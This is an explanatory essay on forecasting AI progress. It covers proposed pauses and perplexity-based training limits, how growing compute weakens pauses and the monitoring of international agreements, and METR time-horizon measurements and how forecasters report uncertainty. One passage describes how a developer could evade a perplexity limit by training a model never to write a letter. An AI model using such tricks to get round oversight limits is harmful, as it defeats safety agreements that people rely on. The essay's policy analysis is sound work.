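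A waiting period reduces the slope, most of all when AI is doing most of the research. But the older model is never very far behind, so Gould and Bostock find a delay of only about four months. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and they conclude that his current proposals wouldn't.

Slowing the leader late in the takeoff also has a drawback. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country that restrains its own companies while a rival keeps racing. In the simulation, making companies wait before using new models for research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world overall, because the rival can catch up when both have very capable systems.

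### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes limits based on how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

This holds if the loss uses natural logarithms, as it usually does. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

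According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI's Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.0, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. These losses can't be meaningfully compared with the floor of about 1.8 in the refitted Chinchilla equation, because OpenAI tests on its own internal code. Under the proposed rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a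 date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Companies can share a limit only if their measurements are comparable. If one company's tokens average four bytes of text and another's average five, two equally good predictors could have losses of 0.8 and 1.0 per token. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable to OpenAI's figures because it used OpenAI's test set and tokenizer. For other companies, it suggests measuring loss per byte.

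Mint's *Explained* recounts several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself lists. One is that nobody knows the floor. If it is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the removable loss, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only a fifth. Another is that reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without reducing its loss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set a little below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the rise of reasoning models. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact.

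Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but prefer other ways to slow progress. A company could evade the limit, for instance by training a model never to write the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would then be infinite, though it might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to reach SAR through further training alone.

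They also worry that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the limit without being able to use them fully. When the limit ended, companies could apply all these improvements at once and return almost to the old trend. A forecaster should therefore model slower progress while a limit is in force and then a possible jump, not just a lower slope.

### How growing compute weakens a pause

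Growth in computing power has a similar effect. In Gan's model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, and compute doubles every six months whether or not development continues. A company therefore progresses faster after a pause than it did before.

Gan assumes that an uninterrupted takeoff, from full coding automation to TED-AI, lasts 18 months. The equation implies the following delays if a developer stops all capability research at the start and later resumes at full speed.

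| Length of the stop | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| 6 months | about 2.4 months |
| 1 year | about 5 months |
| 2 years | about 12.5 months |

Even a complete six-week stop would set progress back by only about two weeks in this model. The calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips as before, but a company that expected a long pause would probably buy fewer (the Lucas critique). Safety researchers would still have the whole pause to work.

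Growing compute also makes an international agreement harder to sustain. Gan considers a leader and a follower that both stop at their current capabilities, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly restarted right away, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have much more compute and the leader's capability would not have changed. The leader would then have much less time to detect the cheating and respond.

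With less time, both countries have to spend more on monitoring, and eventually it costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the countries also do agreed and verified safety research, it happens after 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, after 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement is never worthwhile. Gan presents these figures as an illustration. They depend on assumed gains for each country, and the initial 12 months comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, not from data. The qualitative result is more robust, since a fixed set of inspections provides less security each year if compute keeps growing.

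### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of an SAR in 2027 assumes that companies and governments do not choose to slow down substantially. To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would matter.

Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 15%, or about 56%. If that chance is 50%, the overall probability falls to about 38%, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saying that his timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to slow progress.

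A forecast can also affect the chance of a slowdown, because people who act on its warning may delay the events it predicts. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts much faster progress within a year or two and argues that companies should probably slow down now. The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence soon but has proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

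To continue the example, suppose the chance of a slowdown is 10% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 56% raises the chance of a slowdown to 38%, which lowers the true probability of an SAR in 2027 to 43%, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. Publishing 45% avoids this problem, because the chance of a slowdown is then 33% and the true probability is 45%. In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react, and some may respond to a forecast of rapid progress by racing harder.

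Stating the condition separately lets a forecaster avoid predicting that reaction. But it also makes the forecast harder to grade, because the forecaster could blame almost any miss on a slowdown. A forecaster can prevent this by saying in advance how much each slowdown should matter. Because Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at two to three days, the AI Futures Project can't reasonably blame that delay if no SAR has appeared by the end of 2027.

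## How uncertainty is reported and read

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who has since joined METR, published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, so she gave a 60% chance to a value between 15 and about 40 hours.

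Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. Her range corresponds to doubling times of roughly 4.3 to 8 months.

Five weeks later, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), posted on 5 March, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

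The new estimate alone didn't justify such a large revision. On Cotra's original median path, the horizon would have been about 6.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. Twelve hours is 0.8 doublings above that, less than one standard error given the width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The individual results were better evidence. Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months.

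The data so far suggest that Cotra's first forecast was too low and her second may be too high. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about 16 hours in May, already past her 20th percentile. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Extrapolating at that rate gives a horizon at the end of December of about 60 hours starting from Opus 4.5, or about 95 starting from Opus 4.6. Naam cites a lower estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's capability index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. If that figure is for 50% success, it is close to Cotra's original 80th percentile.

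### Why the range was too narrow

A forecast like Cotra's can miss because the measurements are off, because the forecaster has the wrong slope, or because the trend changes.

Measurement error was already large in January. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the range for an existing model nearly reached Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year. METR gets these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and refitting the curve, and a METR researcher who wrote about the limits of time horizons stresses that the error bars should be taken literally. The intervals still omit some sources of uncertainty, and they widened by 14% when ErnestScribbler also allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

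The slope depends on which years the forecaster fits. The doubling times Greenblatt gave in August 2025 work out to 2.7 doublings a year for 2025, 2.0 for 2024 and 1.7 over the longer run, and the data don't show which of these rates will apply next year.

An example shows how much these two errors leave out. Suppose a forecaster starts from 5 hours in January and expects 24 hours in December, or one doubling every 5.3 months. Measurement error is typically half a doubling, and it affects both the model they start from and the model that holds the record in December. The slope has a standard error of 0.4 doublings a year. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

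√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.81 doublings

The 20th and 80th percentiles of a normal distribution are 0.84 standard errors from the median. Here, that distance is 0.68 doublings, or a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

Suppose the forecaster also sees a 25% chance that the doubling time falls to three months for the whole year, and a 10% chance that it rises to 12 months.

| Errors included | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Chance of more than 100 hours |
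|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 16 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | 0.2% |
| Measurement and slope | 15 hours | 24 hours | 39 hours | 0.6% |
| Measurement, slope and a change of trend | 15 hours | 28 hours | 62 hours | 9% |

The middle row is almost the same as the range Cotra published, though she seems to have chosen hers by judgement. Allowing for a change of trend raises the top of the range by more than half and makes 100 hours about 15 times as likely. But the 25% and 10% are guesses. More data on the old trend would narrow the first two errors but do very little to improve those guesses.

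Slope error matters more in longer forecasts. After three years, it has grown to 1.2 doublings, while measurement error is still about 0.7. The trend also has three years to change instead of one.

Cotra's own reason for doubting the trend concerns the measure. One person has to do a one-hour debugging task from start to finish because each step depends on the last, but several people can work on separate parts of a month-long project. Most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and split much larger projects among the others. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. She doubts that this would work fully, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

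A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. METR already requires tasks that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as separate one-hour tasks. It is less clear how to apply that rule to a large software project.

### Bands, percentiles, models and scenarios

A shaded band around a trend line usually includes, at most, measurement error and uncertainty in the slope. It shows how well past data determine the line, but readers easily mistake it for a range of likely futures. A prediction interval is wider because it also includes the scatter of individual models around the line. Epoch AI's range of 166 to 176 for its index at the end of 2026 is a prediction interval, but it still assumes that the straight line continues.

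A forecaster who gives percentiles can include anything they think relevant, including a change of trend, but readers can't see what went into the numbers. One way to check is to compare an author's forecasts with each other. In the same January post, Cotra predicted that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. By the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, that rise would take Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.8 hours to about 39, rather than the 24 she forecast. She had extended the index at its recent pace but assumed the horizon would grow at a pace closer to its long-run average. The ECI forecast looks like the better one, since Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 at the end of the year.

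Percentiles in the middle of a distribution also reveal little about extremes, so Cotra listed some extreme outcomes separately. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to AI that beats the top human expert in every field and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. Her range for the time horizon alone would not have shown readers that she took these outcomes seriously. In March she kept the 10% estimate, although others had told her it seemed high, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled automation out.

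*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes another good format, which METR used in its assessment of Anthropic. METR gave its statistical interval alongside a wider range based on judgement, so readers can see roughly how much METR allowed for errors that its statistics don't capture.

Conditional forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's dates assuming no deliberate slowdown, separate technical questions from political ones. They help only if people who repeat the forecast also repeat the condition.

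The AI Futures Project also publishes its simulation as an interactive model, so readers can enter their own assumptions and see which ones matter most. Two people whose forecasts differ by five years may find that they disagree about a single parameter. But adjusting the parameters can't reveal a missing cause or a wrong equation. The spread of results reflects only the uncertainty inside the model, which is why a speed-up that the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance could arrive within three months.

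A scenario such as AI 2027 describes one possible future in detail, which helps show how events might interact but is a poor way to state a probability. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. Adding detail therefore makes a scenario less likely to come true, even though it makes the story more convincing. It is fairer to judge a scenario by its mechanism and overall pace than by whether every event happens on schedule. The AI Futures Project tried to do this when it graded its own scenario.

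### How well forecasters have done

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. There is little evidence on whether people who forecast AI capabilities are well calibrated, and much of it comes from forecasters grading their own predictions.

In December 2024, Cotra answered 11 questions about 2025 in a survey run by the group Sage. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she answered, OpenAI announced a jump in the FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. She also expected more public concern about AI than there was, but did reasonably well on four questions about OpenAI's risk categories.

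Cotra's worst miss was on revenue. She predicted that the leading companies' combined annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. Bad data may explain some of the miss. Sage gave a starting figure of $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's who looked into it thought the true figure was about $6.4 billion. She had multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, so the higher figure would have given her a forecast of about $24 billion.

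The AI 2027 scenario made similar errors in 2025, overestimating scores on a coding benchmark and slightly underestimating OpenAI's revenue. In 2026, the errors on capability were underestimates. Cotra's horizon forecast was probably too low, Greenblatt expected a much smaller speed-up than METR found at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project had to move its forecast dates earlier. A forecaster who lowered their benchmark expectations after 2025 would have done worse in 2026.

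Crowd forecasts aren't clearly better. The 73 forecasters who predicted MMLU scores before Chinchilla came out expected progress more than a year later than it happened. This was one question about one benchmark, so it isn't enough to conclude that crowds are generally too cautious.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether any forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated. For 2026, Cotra listed five things she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five she was about as sure it would not, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She expected to get about four right on each list. But someone whose predictions come true only 60% of the time would get at least four out of five about a third of the time. The predictions also aren't independent, since one unexpected advance could change several outcomes.

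A single year's outcome is almost useless for judging between forecasts of a rare event. The Indian Express reports that when a journalist asked METR's researchers for the probability that an intelligence explosion would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to about 10%. If none starts, the most sceptical forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of more than 99%, and the least sceptical about 90%. The result would favour the more sceptical forecast by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, although the two forecasts would justify very different precautions.

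### What people took METR's chart to mean

METR's staff were open about the uncertainty in their numbers. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy". But the chart spread more widely than those cautions did. Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of it, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said it introduced many people to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

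By spring, according to The Indian Express, investors were studying the chart for signs that the boom was ending or speeding up, and AI companies were competing to beat each other's scores. The article describes the horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", which is wrong because the measure is based on 50% success.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that the Opus 4.6 result turned the mood "from feverish to panicked" and that AI is getting twice as good every seven months. The chart shows that the length of tasks doubles, but whether a doubling, such as from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon, makes a model twice as good depends on where it falls on the scale. Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve.

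METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused renewed alarm in May. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the model. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure the model at 80% or 95%.

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability. There is room to measure at higher success rates, as he points out, but it is limited. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, so two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace, would bring it to the 16 hours above which METR stops trusting its measurements. To measure 95% or 99% horizons, METR would also need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If the scoring is broken on one task in fifty,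 even a perfect model can't reach 99% success.

Another mistake is to treat the newest point on the chart as the current state of AI. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test them all. A version of its results page last updated on 8 May lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap at the right-hand edge of the chart may therefore mean only that METR hasn't measured the latest models. Such gaps also affect forecasts like Cotra's, which depend on what METR reports as well as on what models can do.

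### "Most likely year" and "median"

The AI Futures Project had a similar problem with its dates. Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that his timelines had lengthened, and Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* said the project had given up on 2027. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out and thought its reasoning was thin. He now argued that the US government and much of the economy had relied on a fantasy, partly because influential podcasts gave critics little time. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

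The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* also described the December model as a delay to a "doom timeline". It reported that the project had treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and it included Kokotajlo's clarification that the project's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a little longer still, at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

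Both descriptions of the original forecast can be true. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability, which statisticians call the mode. The median is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. When there is a long tail of late dates, the median comes after the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for a milestone:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
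|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 35% | – |

Suppose a forecaster's most likely year for a milestone is 2027 and their median is 2030, with an 80% chance that the milestone does not arrive in 2027. A small revision can also change the most likely year. If the forecaster moves three percentage points from 2027 to 2028, the most likely year becomes 2028, while the median stays at 2030. A newspaper could report this as a one-year delay, although the forecaster has hardly changed their mind.

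The confusion wasn't entirely the readers' fault. A scenario with 2027 in its title was bound to look like a prediction for that year, and the authors knew when they published it that their medians were later. Marcus had a good case that policymakers took the story too literally, but he made a similar mistake in the other direction. He wrote, without giving a probability, that AGI (artificial general intelligence) was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", even though a median around 2030 leaves a substantial chance of earlier dates.

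Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing in November 2026 that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". His group's published forecast is more careful. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and gives only a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo left out both the condition and the range, so someone who read only the quote would miss them.

### Reports that have to keep up

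A careful statement of uncertainty also goes out of date. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for policymakers backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why its team added an interim Key Update that October. When the report came out, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from about 5% to 25%.

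An annual schedule becomes less adequate as progress speeds up. As a rough example, suppose a report takes four months to write and its successor comes out a year after it. By then, the newest data in the old report will be 16 months old. If frontier time horizons double every seven months, they will have grown about fivefold over those 16 months. If they double every 3.6 months, they will have grown about 22-fold. An update halfway through the year would limit the age of the data to ten months and the growth at the faster rate to about sevenfold.

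The October update states its uncertainty mainly in words. Bengio and colleagues think capabilities are "more likely to continue improving than to plateau", partly because recent gains came largely without bigger training runs, which suggests to them that developers still have clever techniques to find. A large group of experts and governments can agree on such wording more easily than on a percentage, but nobody can score its accuracy afterwards. They cite one numerical judgement, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is 95–100% confident that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. Almost any increase in effectiveness would make this judgement correct, so a policymaker learns very little about how much worse cybercrime is likely to get.
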